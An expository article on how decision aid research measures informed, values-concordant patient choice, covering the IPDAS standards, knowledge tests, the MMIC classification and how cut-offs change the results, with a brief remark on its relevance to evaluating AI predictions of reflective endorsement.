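# Measures of informed and values-concordant choice in patient decision aid research

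## What decision aids are for and what counts as a good choice

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites that help people choose between medical options when the best option depends on what the person cares about. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) covers 209 randomized trials of these aids, involving 71 different decisions and more than 107,000 people. It is the latest edition of a review from Cochrane, an organisation that collects and pools medical trials. Researchers running such trials need a way to tell whether a patient has chosen well, which is harder to determine than whether a drug lowers blood pressure.

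### A knee replacement

A person with worn cartilage in one knee can have the joint replaced or carry on with exercise, painkillers and weight loss. *Knee Osteoarthritis* (2016), a decision aid from the American nonprofit Healthwise, reports that about 80 in 100 people have less pain and can do more after surgery. About 3 or 4 in 100 have a serious complication, such as an infected joint or a heart attack, within three months, and about 11 in 100 will need the knee replaced again within 15 years. Most people take two to three months to get back to their usual activities. *Osteoarthritis of the knee* (2022), a decision aid from a German public body, the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, compares the two options. Pain and function improve in 50 to 80 people out of 100 without surgery, and in 70 to 90 out of 100 with it. About 70 in 100 can put the operation off for at least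 two years.

So surgery works better when the disease is advanced, but the ranges overlap, and the extra relief comes with risk and months of recovery. Researchers call a decision like this preference-sensitive because there is more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. Such decisions are common. Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017), in the previous edition of the Cochrane review, cite a grading of 3,000 treatments in which only 11 percent were rated clearly beneficial and half had too little evidence to judge.

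Suppose two patients have equally bad knees and have read the same figures. One chooses surgery because she badly misses hill walking. The other declines because she looks after a disabled husband and cannot be off her feet for three months. Both may well be choosing sensibly. If the hill walker then gets an infection and ends up worse off than before, did she choose badly?

Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, argue that a bad outcome does not make a choice bad. They write that a choice under uncertainty is a bet and should be judged by its odds. On Healthwise's figures, if 100 people chose surgery for excellent reasons, 3 or 4 of them would still have a serious complication, and a researcher who scored choices by outcome would rate those few as poor choices because of bad luck. Averaging over many patients would cancel out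 the luck, but Sepucha and colleagues also object that scoring by outcome needs one standard for everybody, such as that less pain or a longer life is always better. Some patients turn down chemotherapy because they would rather avoid severe side effects now than gain some extra survival. A trial that measured only length of survival would record their choice as a failure of the aid.

People outside the field still ask whether decision aids improve health. That is a fair question about anything a health service pays for, but it is separate from whether people chose well.

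### What an aid contains, and how it differs from a consent form

At a minimum, an aid states the decision, gives the evidence on each option, and helps patients work out how much they care about the benefits and harms. The Healthwise leaflet does all of this in 11 pages. It has a table comparing the options, followed by a five-question quiz on the facts. Readers then rate five reasons from 0 to 10, including relieving pain, avoiding surgery and avoiding a long recovery. They mark which way they are leaning at the start and at the end, and answer four yes-or-no questions about how sure they feel. Instead of ratings, the German aid has a blank table with columns for what readers like and dislike about each treatment. Both leaflets are meant for use alongside a doctor's advice, and neither ends with a recommendation.

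A consent form, unlike a decision aid, is used after someone has already proposed a treatment. Washington State law (*RCW 7.70.060*) requires the form to describe "the nature and character of the proposed treatment" and its anticipated results, in language the patient could reasonably be expected to understand. Once signed, the form counts in court as evidence of informed consent, and a patient who disputes this has to prove otherwise. Its main purpose is to show that the clinician had permission. Stacey, Légaré and colleagues also distinguished consent forms from decision aids in their Cochrane review, excluding any tool whose purpose was to obtain consent to an option that a clinician had already recommended.

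*Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual elements of informed consent as competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the consent itself. None of these concerns what the patient wants from the treatment. A patient could meet all five conditions and still agree to an operation that does little for anything they care about.

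Informed consent and decision aids overlap somewhat in purpose. A *PLoS Medicine* editorial, *Making the “Right” Health Care Decisions* (2009), treats consent as a process in which patient and clinician must reach a mutual understanding of the alternatives, which is close to the purpose of a decision aid. Washington State law also lets a clinician use a signed acknowledgment of shared decision making in place of the ordinary consent form.

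### Effective decisions, informed choices and decision quality

If outcomes cannot be used to judge whether a choice was good, the judgment has to rest on the choice itself. The definition most of the field uses goes back to 1989, when two Canadian nursing researchers, Annette O'Connor and Linda O'Brien-Pallas, described an "effective decision" as one that is informed, consistent with the decision-maker's values, and acted on.

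In 2001 the British psychologist Theresa Marteau and colleagues applied almost the same wording to screening under the name "informed choice", and based a questionnaire on it, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC). An informed choice rests on relevant knowledge, fits the chooser's values and is carried out. By this definition, someone who decides to have a test but never turns up has not made an informed choice. The new name suits screening, where people are invited by letter and often decide whether to go without talking to a clinician.

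Karen Sepucha, a health services researcher in Boston, and her colleagues prefer the term "decision quality". On their definition, a decision is better the more the patient knows about the options and the more closely the treatment they receive fits what they want from it. Decision quality is therefore a matter of degree, whereas an informed choice either happened or did not. It also depends on the treatment patients receive rather than the one they choose, and surgeons, waiting lists and insurers affect what they receive. A woman who knows the facts and wants a knee replacement for good reasons, but cannot get one, scores badly even though she decided well. Sepucha and colleagues leave open whether researchers should measure the option chosen or the option carried out.

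All three definitions require knowledge of the facts, a match between the option and the person's values, and, in some form, that the choice takes effect. None of them covers how the patient makes the choice. A patient who knew every figure in the leaflet and then tossed a coin would count as having chosen well if the coin landed on the option that suited them. Bekker, Thornton and colleagues (1999) defined an informed decision more strictly, as a reasoned choice made by a reasonable individual using relevant information about all the possible courses of action. That is arguably nearer to what most people mean by a good decision, but it is much harder to observe, which may be part of why the looser definition prevailed.

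Even the looser definition has not produced agreement. Sprosen and colleagues compared 16 systematic reviews of these measures and found no two that defined the same concept identically. Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation*, compare informed choice to justice. One could define a just verdict as one where the jury weighs the necessary evidence and the sentence fits society's values, but people trying to classify real verdicts would disagree at every step about which evidence mattered and whether the jury had understood it. They suspect that informed choice is a similarly philosophical idea, and that researchers do better to report its parts separately than to declare whether it occurred. The comparison seems to hold better for the overall judgment that a choice was informed than for the parts. A researcher can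 check whether a patient knows that 3 or 4 people in 100 have a serious complication, though somebody still has to decide that the patient ought to know it.

### The international standards

For many trials, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration sets the criteria for decision aids. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, date it to 2003 and describe its aim as a shared framework for developing and evaluating aids. More than 100 researchers, clinicians, patients and policymakers from 14 countries agreed on the first criteria through a Delphi process, a survey in several rounds in which panel members see the group's earlier answers before they vote again.

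One of the 12 dimensions they settled on concerns effectiveness and sets out what a trial should measure. An aid should improve both decision quality and the process of deciding, which includes whether patients recognise that there is a decision to make, feel informed, feel clear about what matters to them, discuss their goals with a clinician and take part in the decision. Patients report whether they feel informed, which is part of the process, and researchers use factual questions to test whether they are informed, which is part of decision quality. The results can differ, since a patient may feel well informed but have the numbers wrong.

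Cochrane's reviewers later reorganised their results around this scheme, so it now shapes how most people read the evidence. Washington State drew on it when it began certifying decision aids in 2016. The newest version, IPDAS 5.0, dates from March 2025. In *Policy Brief*, Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) address it to policymakers and to anyone who certifies, appraises or develops decision aids.

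The scheme specifies what to measure far better than how to measure it. Sepucha and colleagues reviewed 86 trials and found 17 different instruments for the process alone, and no trial had reported on every part of process and quality. Ghanouni and colleagues point out that the standards also reflect the judgment of the people who wrote them. For example, the checklist includes telling people about overdiagnosis, which is when screening finds disease that would never have caused them trouble. Some people consider that essential and others think it frightens patients for no benefit, a disagreement that no trial result could settle.

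### Reflective endorsement

An older philosophical idea, reflective endorsement, underlies all of this. It is the approval a person would give a choice or judgment after becoming informed and thinking it through. Some philosophers hold that this approval is what makes something good for a person, and their theories are called full-information accounts.

On Peter Railton's well-known 1986 account, what is good for you is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want the actual you to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are what is good for him. The informed Lonnie acts as an adviser. What he would want for himself could be quite different, because he is in a different position,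 so the actual Lonnie does not have to copy it.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that there may be no such adviser. To be fully informed about the lives open to you, you would have to know what each is like from the inside, which depends on the character of the person living it. A temperament that lets someone appreciate one life can make another impossible to appreciate, so it is unclear whether anyone could appreciate and compare them all from a single point of view. And someone who did might have changed so much that the original person had no particular reason to listen to them.

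Decision aids avoid the worst of this problem because the patient needs only half a dozen facts about a knee, not experience of every possible life. A smaller version of the problem remains. In an online trial described in the *PLoS Medicine* editorial, Cheryl Carling and colleagues gave 2,978 people one of six presentations of how far statins reduce the risk of heart disease. Whatever their prior values, more people chose the drug when they saw the benefit as a relative reduction (for example, a cut of one third rather than a fall from 6 people in 100 to 4). The scenario was hypothetical, so real patients might be less easy to sway. But if equally accurate presentations lead to different choices, there may be no single answer to what a person would want if informed, even when the decision is about one drug.

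Decision aid research is relevant to testing AI systems that predict what people would endorse on reflection. A person's first reaction is a poor test of such a prediction because reflection might change it. Later approval isn't reliable either, because people approve of things they have misunderstood. Decision aid researchers face a similar problem, since they can't look up the correct choice for an individual patient. They have spent more than thirty years trying to work around this by informing people, checking what they understood, asking what matters to them, and seeing whether the choice fits. The methods that failed may be as useful to someone testing an AI system as the ones that worked.

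### Statistical terms

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients by chance to receive either the decision aid or usual care. This makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the aid. Because the trial compares groups, it cannot show that any particular patient chose better because of the aid.

Researchers usually summarize a yes-or-no outcome with the risk ratio, which is the proportion of "yes" in one group divided by the proportion in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the "risk" can be of a good outcome. In the 2017 review by Stacey and colleagues, 269 in every 1,000 people under usual care had an accurate idea of the chances of benefit and harm. The risk ratio for decision aids was 2.10, which gives 565 in every 1,000. Ratios can mislead when reported without the underlying proportions, since going from 1 to 2 percent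 and going from 40 to 80 percent both give a ratio of 2.

For scores, researchers report the mean difference, which is one group's average minus the other's. In the 2024 edition, people with an aid scored on average 11.90 points higher on knowledge tests scaled from 0 to 100.

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the risk ratio of 2.10, the interval is wide, from 1.66 to 2.66 (447 to 716 people per 1,000), but all of it lies above 1. For decision regret, the 2024 edition gives a mean difference of −1.23, with an interval from −3.05 to 0.59. This interval includes zero, so the trials are compatible with no effect on regret or with a reduction of up to about three points.

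Reliability and validity are properties of the measuring instrument. A reliable questionnaire gives similar results when the same person fills it in twice and nothing has changed, and its items correlate with one another. A valid one measures what it is meant to measure. A quiz about hospital parking could be reliable without measuring whether patients understand the risks of surgery. In two of the reviews that Sprosen and colleagues examined, only 21 to 23 percent of trials reported on the reliability of their instruments, and 6 to 16 percent on validity. Researchers often check validity by comparing a new instrument with an accepted one. They cannot do this for the match between choices and values because no gold standard exists, as Stacey and colleagues noted in 2017.

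## Testing whether the patient is informed

Knowledge is the easiest part of a good choice to test, because many questions about a treatment have a right answer. But there is no standard set of questions, so researchers have to decide what to ask. Sepucha and colleagues reviewed 86 trials and counted 59 uses of a knowledge measure, 36 of which involved a new measure written for the study. To interpret a finding that an aid raised knowledge scores, readers therefore need to know which questions were on the test.

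### Writing the questions

Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) built a test for people considering a joint replacement, described in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*. They drew candidate facts from the clinical literature and patient focus groups. Then 88 patients and 51 clinical experts rated the facts, and survey specialists wrote questions on the key ones. Ten patients filled in a draft in front of an interviewer and explained how they had understood each question. Finally, 382 patients and 45 doctors and nurses took the test by post. The patients had either had the operation or discussed it with a doctor and decided against it.

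Some of the questions, in shortened form, with the share of each group who got them right:

| Question | Answer that scores | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens to the pain over time without surgery? | It gets worse | 90% | 87% |
| Can exercise help relieve the pain? | Yes | 57% | 72% |
| How many months do most people take to get back to usual activities after surgery? | 3 to 9 | 62% | 63% |
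| How many people need the same joint replaced again in less than 15 years? | Less than half, or almost none | 48% | 91% |
| Out of 100 people, how many have less pain when walking after surgery? | 76 to 100 | 66% | 80% |
| Out of 100 people, how many have a serious complication within three months? | Fewer than 5 | 43% | 69% |

A patient's score on the recovery question can depend on where the writer draws the lines between answers. Healthwise's leaflet says recovery from a knee replacement takes two to three months. A patient who had learned that figure would have to choose between "1 to 2 months", which scores nothing, and "3 to 9 months", which scores a point. About a quarter of the clinicians chose "1 to 2 months". The question about repeat operations is too lenient. Healthwise's figure is about 11 in 100, but someone who expects 40 people in 100 to need a new joint gets the same point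 as someone who expects 1 in 100.

Developers also drop questions after trying them out. They cut one on the usefulness of imaging from the joint replacement test because only 43 percent of clinicians answered it correctly. For a similar test on breast cancer surgery, Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring decision quality*, treated a question as too easy if healthy volunteers scored above 80 percent and too hard if clinicians averaged below 50 percent. They dropped two questions for being too easy. Dropping easy questions makes sense for comparing groups, since a question everyone gets right can't reveal a difference, but it makes less sense for finding out whether a patient is informed, because a fact can matter even when most people know it. If most clinicians miss a question, it may be badly written, or the clinicians may not know something their patients need to know.

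### Scoring and pass marks

Each question is worth one point, questions with several parts split the point between them, and the total is converted to a percentage. "Not sure" counts as wrong. On the question about serious complications, 30 percent of patients ticked "not sure" and no clinician did. Among the patients who picked a number, about 64 percent were right, close to the 69 percent of clinicians. Most of the gap between patients and clinicians on that question therefore came from patients who admitted they didn't know, rather than from false beliefs. The scoring doesn't distinguish between the two, although a patient who knows she lacks a figure is probably more likely to ask for it than one who has the wrong figure in mind.

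In the breast cancer test, Sepucha and colleagues scored a skipped question as though the patient had guessed. Skipping a question with four possible answers therefore earned a quarter of a point, while answering "not sure" earned nothing. Patients skipped so few questions that this can hardly have affected the averages.

Scoring every question equally also treats the facts being tested as equally important. In the joint replacement study, 92 percent of clinicians thought it essential for patients to know the chance of a serious complication, but only 50 percent thought it essential for them to know the side effects of medicines, and each question is worth one point. Ghanouni and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the results for each question, so that readers can give more weight to the facts they consider important.

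Researchers usually check such a test by seeing whether it separates groups that ought to differ. On the joint replacement test, clinicians averaged 78 percent and patients averaged 61 percent. In a separate randomized trial, patients with a decision aid averaged 68 percent and patients without one averaged 54 percent. The breast cancer test separated groups less well. Clinicians averaged 88 percent, but patients averaged 53 percent and hospital employees who had never had the disease averaged 49 percent. The difference between patients and employees was small enough to be due to chance. The patients had made their decision about two and a half years earlier and may have forgotten a good deal, while the employees may have learned about the disease at work. Newly diagnosed women who took an earlier, shorter version just after using a decision aid averaged 86 percent. It seems best to test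 people close to the time they decide.

Researchers need a pass mark to classify individual patients as informed, though not to compare average scores between trial groups. Some use the median score in their own sample, which means about half the participants fail however much they all know. Others use the midpoint of the scale. Sepucha and colleagues suggest 68 percent, the average score in their decision aid group, but roughly half of the patients who had just used the aid would probably fail. In 2001 Marteau and colleagues hoped that someone would develop an absolute standard. Fifteen years later Ghanouni and colleagues found little progress and doubted that such a standard was realistic, even though moving the pass mark can change the proportion of patients classified as making an informed choice from a small minority to a large majority.

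### Gist, numbers and perceived risk

A woman may know that breast screening saves lives without knowing that, on one British estimate, it saves about one life for every 200 women screened. Psychologists call the first kind of knowledge gist. The answer to a gist question is usually a direction or a comparison. One question in the breast cancer test is whether women live longer after a mastectomy (removal of the whole breast) or after a lumpectomy (removal of only the tumour) followed by radiation. Fifty-seven percent of patients knew that there is no difference.

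Numerical questions either offer a set of ranges, as in the table, or leave a blank for the patient to fill in. The breast cancer test originally had two questions with blanks, and an answer was counted as correct if it fell within a range medical experts had set beforehand. Sometimes a patient needs only the gist. For example, a woman who knows that survival is equal can focus on the other differences. But "surgery has some risk" is true whether 3 or 30 people in 100 have a serious complication, and many patients would decide differently in the two cases.

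A person's risk perception is accurate when their estimate of how likely an outcome is agrees with the evidence. Researchers ask for the estimate, compare it with the figure for similar patients, and mark it accurate or inaccurate. Cochrane's reviewers then report the share of people whose estimates were accurate. Sepucha and colleagues found that 21 of the 86 trials had measured accurate risk perception.

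Numerical knowledge and risk perception are hard to separate, because a question about 100 people in general can be used to measure either. The distinction matters most when patients think of themselves as exceptions. A man may know that 3 or 4 people in 100 have a serious complication and still feel certain that he won't be one of them. He would pass the knowledge question but fail on risk perception. If he is much fitter than the average patient, though, some of his optimism is justified, and scoring him against the general figure would be unfair.

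### Deciding which facts matter

When Marteau and colleagues introduced the MMIC, they gave three ways to decide which facts are relevant to a screening choice. Researchers can follow professional guidelines, ask people who have been screened, or find out which knowledge leads to good outcomes.

British researchers often turn to the guidelines of the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The Council tells doctors to give patients the information they "want or need" about benefits, risks and burdens. Ghanouni and colleagues point out that this guidance has to cover all of medicine, so it can't determine what a test about breast screening should include. The Council also tells doctors not to assume what a patient wants to know, but a screening programme that posts the same leaflet to everyone can't avoid doing so. The IPDAS standards are more detailed, but they still reflect the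 judgment of the people who wrote them.

Asking the public is also difficult, because people disagree about how much information to give. In a survey of older British adults, a large majority wanted all the available information on risks and benefits, which is more than any leaflet could hold. Other members of the public have wanted researchers to play down the risks of screening or leave them out, for fear of putting people off. People also can't ask for a fact they have never heard of. Overdiagnosis is the hardest case, since a woman treated for a cancer that would never have troubled her can't tell that this happened, and may well believe that screening saved her life.

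The outcome approach sounds more objective, but someone has to choose the outcome first, which brings back the objection to judging decisions by how they turn out. Mann, Kellar and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of informed-choice invitations on diabetes screening knowledge, attitude and intentions*, cite evidence that people who know more about screening are less anxious when a clinic calls them back for further tests. On that basis, what a recall means would be a relevant fact. But if the goal is low anxiety, overdiagnosis might have to be left out because it worries people, and if the goal is high attendance, so might anything that discourages people from attending.

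When a group revised the leaflet for England's breast screening programme, the academics generally wanted detailed explanations of the scientific caveats, but prospective users found them distracting.

Experts also disagree with each other, sometimes about the facts. Estimates of how much overdiagnosis breast screening causes vary widely, and Ghanouni and colleagues report that further research has added to the uncertainty. A researcher who writes a numerical question about overdiagnosis therefore has to decide which estimates to count as correct. Ghanouni and colleagues suggest that researchers explain why they chose each fact and cite the evidence behind each correct answer. This lets readers see where the disagreement affects a score, though it doesn't resolve it.

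### The diabetes invitation experiment

If scores on a reasonable test go up, one might expect people's preferences to shift as well, and doctors have worried that honest information about the limits of screening would put people off. Mann and colleagues tested this with 417 people aged 40 to 69, recruited by market researchers in British town centres in 2006. Each participant read one of two kinds of invitation to a diabetes screening appointment, chosen at random, and imagined that it had come from their own doctor.

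The standard invitation went to 139 people and described only the benefits. The other 278 received an "informed choice" invitation, which began by stressing that the decision was theirs. It gave the likely test results as numbers out of 100, explained that early treatment has limited benefits, and warned of needless worry after a false alarm. It also had space for people to list good and bad things (or feelings) about being screened and to record a decision. Two weeks later an interviewer visited people in both groups at home and read out a questionnaire, which 407 people completed without looking at the invitation again.

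The knowledge test had eight multiple-choice questions. People who had read the informed choice invitation answered an average of 5.49 correctly, compared with 3.89 in the standard group (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 1.29 to 1.92). Attitudes to screening hardly differed, averaging 6.25 and 6.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. Intention to attend was slightly stronger in the informed group, at 4.17 compared with 3.68 on a scale from −5.8 to 5.8, but the confidence interval for that difference just included zero.

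Mann and colleagues expected knowledge to change attitude, and attitude to change intention. Attitude and intention were strongly correlated, at 0.64 (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), but the correlation between knowledge and attitude was only 0.01. On average, people who knew more about diabetes screening viewed it about as favourably as people who knew less.

They offer two explanations. People may accept a general fact without applying it to themselves, so someone who knows that many people gain nothing from screening still expects to benefit. Or the facts may have made some people keener and others more doubtful, leaving the average unchanged. The harms described in the invitation were also mild. Attitudes were already so favourable that they had little room to rise, but they had plenty of room to fall, as critics had feared they would.

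The information may also have had little to do with what these people cared about. Someone who wants to know whether they have diabetes may want to know just as much after learning that early treatment helps less than they thought. Their preference would then have stayed the same after they considered the facts, as one would hope in an informed choice. But a knowledge test can't distinguish this person from someone who remembered the facts and never used them.

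The wider evidence is mixed on whether preferences are usually this stable. If they were, an uninformed preference would often be a fair guide to an informed one. Mann and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of written information about screening. Knowledge rose in five of the eight trials that tested it, but only one of the four that measured attitudes found a change, in which people became more negative. They also cite a trial in which a decision aid led to fewer requests for prostate cancer tests, where the possible harms are much more serious.

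The same diabetes invitation later went to real patients in a trial called DICISION. The researchers hypothesized in *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes* that it would lower attendance, especially among poorer people, but they found no difference between the two invitations. Fewer people came than responses to the imagined appointments had suggested, particularly in deprived areas, and Mann and colleagues suspect that practical obstacles kept them away.

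### Why feeling informed is not enough

The "feeling uninformed" part of a common questionnaire on decisional conflict asks patients whether they feel informed. This is much easier than testing their knowledge, but how informed patients feel does not always match what they know. Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge*, studied 573 patients at 10 American clinics, each of which switched from usual care to a web-based aid at a randomly assigned time. Patients in the decision aid group felt more informed, averaging 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8. They scored 69.6 percent against 66.1 on a five-question version of the breast cancer test, but this difference was not statistically significant.

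Only 44 percent of the decision aid group had looked at the aid, so this is weak evidence about what it teaches people who use it. Patients also rated how informed they felt before they saw the surgeon but took the test afterwards, by which time the surgeon may have helped the usual care group catch up. These limitations less easily explain the results on education. After adjustment for other characteristics, women without a college degree scored about 6 points lower on the test but felt no less informed. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (Sepucha, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2010), a survey of 2,575 American adults, found a similar pattern, according to a news report by ecancer. Those with the least income and education were the most likely to feel that they had enough information.

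Patients can't easily tell when they haven't been told something. *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment* (Fricke, Garau and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of European cancer patients about treatments that combine several drugs or methods. Of the 985 who answered both questions, 26 percent felt they had received enough information but said their oncologist had never discussed a combination. Fricke and colleagues conclude that judging patients by whether they feel informed misclassifies about one in four. That is probably too strong, since combined treatment may not have suited all of these patients, and the survey relied on volunteers and their memories. The comparison of benefits and harms is more informative, as 195 people could name a benefit of combined treatment but no harm, and only 55 could name a harm but no benefit.

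Patients may judge their own knowledge more accurately as they learn. In *An interactive, online decision aid assessing patient goals and preferences*, a small pilot study of patients with a narrowed heart valve, the correlation between self-rated and tested knowledge was about zero at the start and 0.51 after patients had used the aid and seen a clinician. Researchers still need to test patients' knowledge to find out whether their self-ratings have become more accurate.

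Tests are also biased, because a low score can reflect trouble with the questions as well as ignorance of the facts. Patients with a high school education or less took 6.8 minutes to complete the breast cancer test, compared with 5.3 for college graduates. Respondents to the joint replacement test were mostly white and fairly well educated, and Sepucha and colleagues had no data on how it works for people who read poorly. The lower scores among less educated women in the American trial could therefore come from the aid, the surgeon's explanations or the wording of the test. Mann and colleagues reduced the problem by writing their invitations for a reading age of 11 and having interviewers read the questions aloud. Interviews cost more than posted forms, though, and people may be less willing to tell a stranger in their home that they don't want to be screened.

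## Classifying a choice from knowledge, attitude and behaviour

A knowledge test can show that a woman understands a screening test, but not that having it was the right choice for her. The MMIC therefore combines a knowledge test with the person's rating of the screening test and a record of whether they had it. Researchers have adapted it for cancer screening, genetic tests and drug treatment for multiple sclerosis. Sprosen and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies of reproductive genetic screening, 17 of which used the MMIC.

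### How the MMIC works

Marteau and colleagues developed the MMIC for pregnant women deciding about a blood test that estimates the chance of Down syndrome. A woman answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as which conditions the test screens for, and gets a point for each correct answer. She then rates having the test on four seven-point scales: harmful or beneficial, unimportant or important, a bad thing or a good thing, unpleasant or pleasant. The ratings add up to an attitude score between 4 and 28. Later the researchers check whether she had the test.

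Two cut-offs divide these scores into good or poor knowledge and positive or negative attitude. Since each woman also either had the test or didn't, there are eight possible combinations. Only two count as informed, and both require good knowledge: the woman has a positive attitude and has the test, or has a negative attitude and doesn't have it. A screening programme therefore can't raise its rate of informed choice just by persuading more people to attend.

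The remaining six combinations all count as uninformed, although they have little in common. A woman who understood the test and wanted it but couldn't get back to the clinic is in the same category as a woman who had the test without knowing what it was for. Lewis, Hill and colleagues acknowledge in *Development and validation of a measure of informed choice for women* that the MMIC can't allow for practical obstacles such as time or cost. This follows from the definition, which requires the person to carry out the choice.

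### Why it asks about attitude

The definition of informed choice refers to values, but none of the four rating scales measures values directly. The MMIC draws on the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's attitude to an action depends on what they expect it to lead to and how much they care about each result. If the theory is right, a woman's attitude to having the test reflects her values.

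Broader values would also be a poor guide to this choice. Suppose two women would never end a pregnancy. One wants the test so that she can prepare for a disabled child, and the other sees no use in knowing. They would answer a question about abortion the same way but a question about having the test differently.

The drawback is that an attitude score doesn't show the reasons behind the attitude. Lewis and colleagues interviewed a woman whose neutral score probably came from a dislike of needles, though she welcomed the test as a chance for reassurance. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of an ultrasound scan in pregnancy, asked women whether the scan was frightening, but a woman can be frightened of a scan and still be sure that she wants it.

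The attitude rating also covers only one option. This works if the alternative is to do nothing, but the women in *Offering non‐invasive prenatal testing as part of routine clinical service* could choose between a blood test, an invasive test and no further testing. The researchers excluded women who had declined the blood test and gone straight to the invasive one, because many of them had a positive attitude to the blood test and the MMIC would have classified their choice as inconsistent. These women presumably preferred the invasive test, perhaps because it gives a definite answer. Other methods avoid this problem by asking about separate attributes and calculating which option best matches the answers.

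Asking a woman whether having a test would be a good thing is quite close to asking whether she will have it. If her two answers agree, that is weaker evidence that her choice fits her values than if she had described her concerns without reference to the test and her choice matched them.

It is best to give the questionnaire before the person decides, because people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, and a later rating may partly reflect the choice. But Lewis and colleagues gave women the questionnaire after taking their blood, and Krohn-Hansen, Bjorvatn and colleagues (2026), in *Translation and adaptation of the multidimensional measure of informed choice*, asked Norwegian women to complete it within three weeks of the blood sample. Either delay could make attitudes and choices appear to agree more than they did when the women were deciding.

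However, researchers who ask early may not yet know what the person will do, so some use intention instead of behaviour. *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, the protocol for a breast screening trial, counts women who say they "definitely will" or are "likely to" attend as intending to be screened. Intention is an imperfect substitute, as attendance in the diabetes trial showed.

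### The first 42 women

In 2001, Marteau and colleagues published the classification for 42 women. In each row, the last column combines the cell for women who favoured the test but didn't have it with the cell for women who were against it but did.

| Knowledge | Positive attitude, had the test | Negative attitude, no test | Attitude and behaviour disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 14 | 4 | 9 (7 and 2) |
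| Poor | 7 | 2 | 6 (4 and 2) |

Eighteen of the 42 women, or 43 percent, made an informed choice (the 14 and the 4 in the top row). Attitude and behaviour agreed for 27 women, or 64 percent, whatever their knowledge.

Some of this agreement would occur even if attitude had no influence on behaviour. If most women favour a test and most women have it, many will do both by chance. The agreement expected by chance can be calculated from the 2001 counts, though Marteau and colleagues did not report it.

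On one of the two variables, attitude and behaviour, the women split 32 to 10, and on the other they split 25 to 17. The formula treats the two alike, so it makes no difference which split belongs to which. If they were unrelated, the expected share of matches would be

(32 × 25 + 10 × 17) ÷ (42 × 42) = 0.55

or about 23 women. The actual number was 27, only four more. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that expresses agreement as a share of what was possible beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement:

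kappa = (0.64 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.21

This is low, and with so few women the four extra matches could be due to chance. Knowledge also made little difference to matching. Attitude and behaviour agreed for 18 of the 27 women with good knowledge (67 percent) and 9 of the 15 with poor knowledge (60 percent).

By the same arithmetic, if the 27 women with good knowledge had made choices that matched their attitudes only at the chance rate of 55 percent, about 15 of the 42 women, or 35 percent, would still have counted as informed. The published rate of 43 percent should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero, and a rate of informed choice is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. This does not show that the women chose badly, and 42 people are too few to say much about prenatal screening in general.

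### What happens when the cut-offs move

Marteau and colleagues set both cut-offs at the median scores in their sample. Sprosen and colleagues list these cut-offs as above 4 for knowledge and above 22 for attitude. The midpoint of the attitude scale is 16. A woman who circled 5 out of 7 on all four scales would score 20, so her attitude would count as negative on the MMIC even though every answer was favourable. If she then had the test, her choice would count as uninformed.

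Because a median depends on the sample, the same answers could count as a positive attitude in one hospital and a negative attitude in another where women were keener on the test.

Moving the knowledge cut-off also changes the rate of informed choice in the 2001 counts. If the pass mark were low enough for everybody to pass, all 27 women whose attitude and behaviour agreed would count as informed, and the rate would rise from 43 to 64 percent. If it were so high that nobody passed, the rate would be zero. In a survey of women invited to their first breast screening, cited by Ghanouni and colleagues, 88 percent had made an informed choice with a pass mark of 8 out of 13, but only 19 percent had with a pass mark of 13. The mammography protocol also uses a 13-question test and sets its pass mark at 8, the more lenient of these two marks.

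Other studies have set the pass mark for knowledge differently. *Choosing between Higher and Lower Resolution Microarrays*, a study of genetic tests in pregnancy, required 5 correct answers out of 7 because the choice was controversial and the researchers wanted a high standard for their counselling. The protocol for *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a trial in multiple sclerosis, sets the pass mark at the score reached by the top 30 percent of patients at the start of the trial. This makes it easy to see whether coaching raises knowledge, but it doesn't show that those 30 percent knew enough.

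The choice of cut-off can change the difference between a trial's groups, as well as the proportion in each group classified as making an informed choice. The ASCO Post's *impact of informed decision making on breast cancer screening* reports a trial in which 24 percent of the intervention group and 15 percent of the control group made an informed choice. When the researchers dropped the requirement to know some numbers and required only knowledge of concepts, the figures became 50 and 19 percent. The difference grew from 9 to 31 percentage points, although the women and their answers were the same.

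Many researchers now divide the attitude scale into positive, neutral and negative thirds and exclude the neutral group from the calculation. This seems fairer than classifying a woman with no strong view as positive or negative, but the neutral group can be large. In *Informed choice of pregnant women regarding noninvasive prenatal testing in Korea*, 38 of 129 women were neutral. Of the other 91, 63 made an informed choice, which is 69 percent of that group but 49 percent of all 129 women.

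The women left out of the calculation are also not a random group. In the Korean study, 32 women declined the test, but only 3 women had a negative attitude. The published counts imply that at least 18 of the 32 decliners were neutral, so the calculation excluded more than half of the decliners. A woman who feels neutral about an optional test and declines it has arguably made a sensible choice.

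### The 2002 validation study

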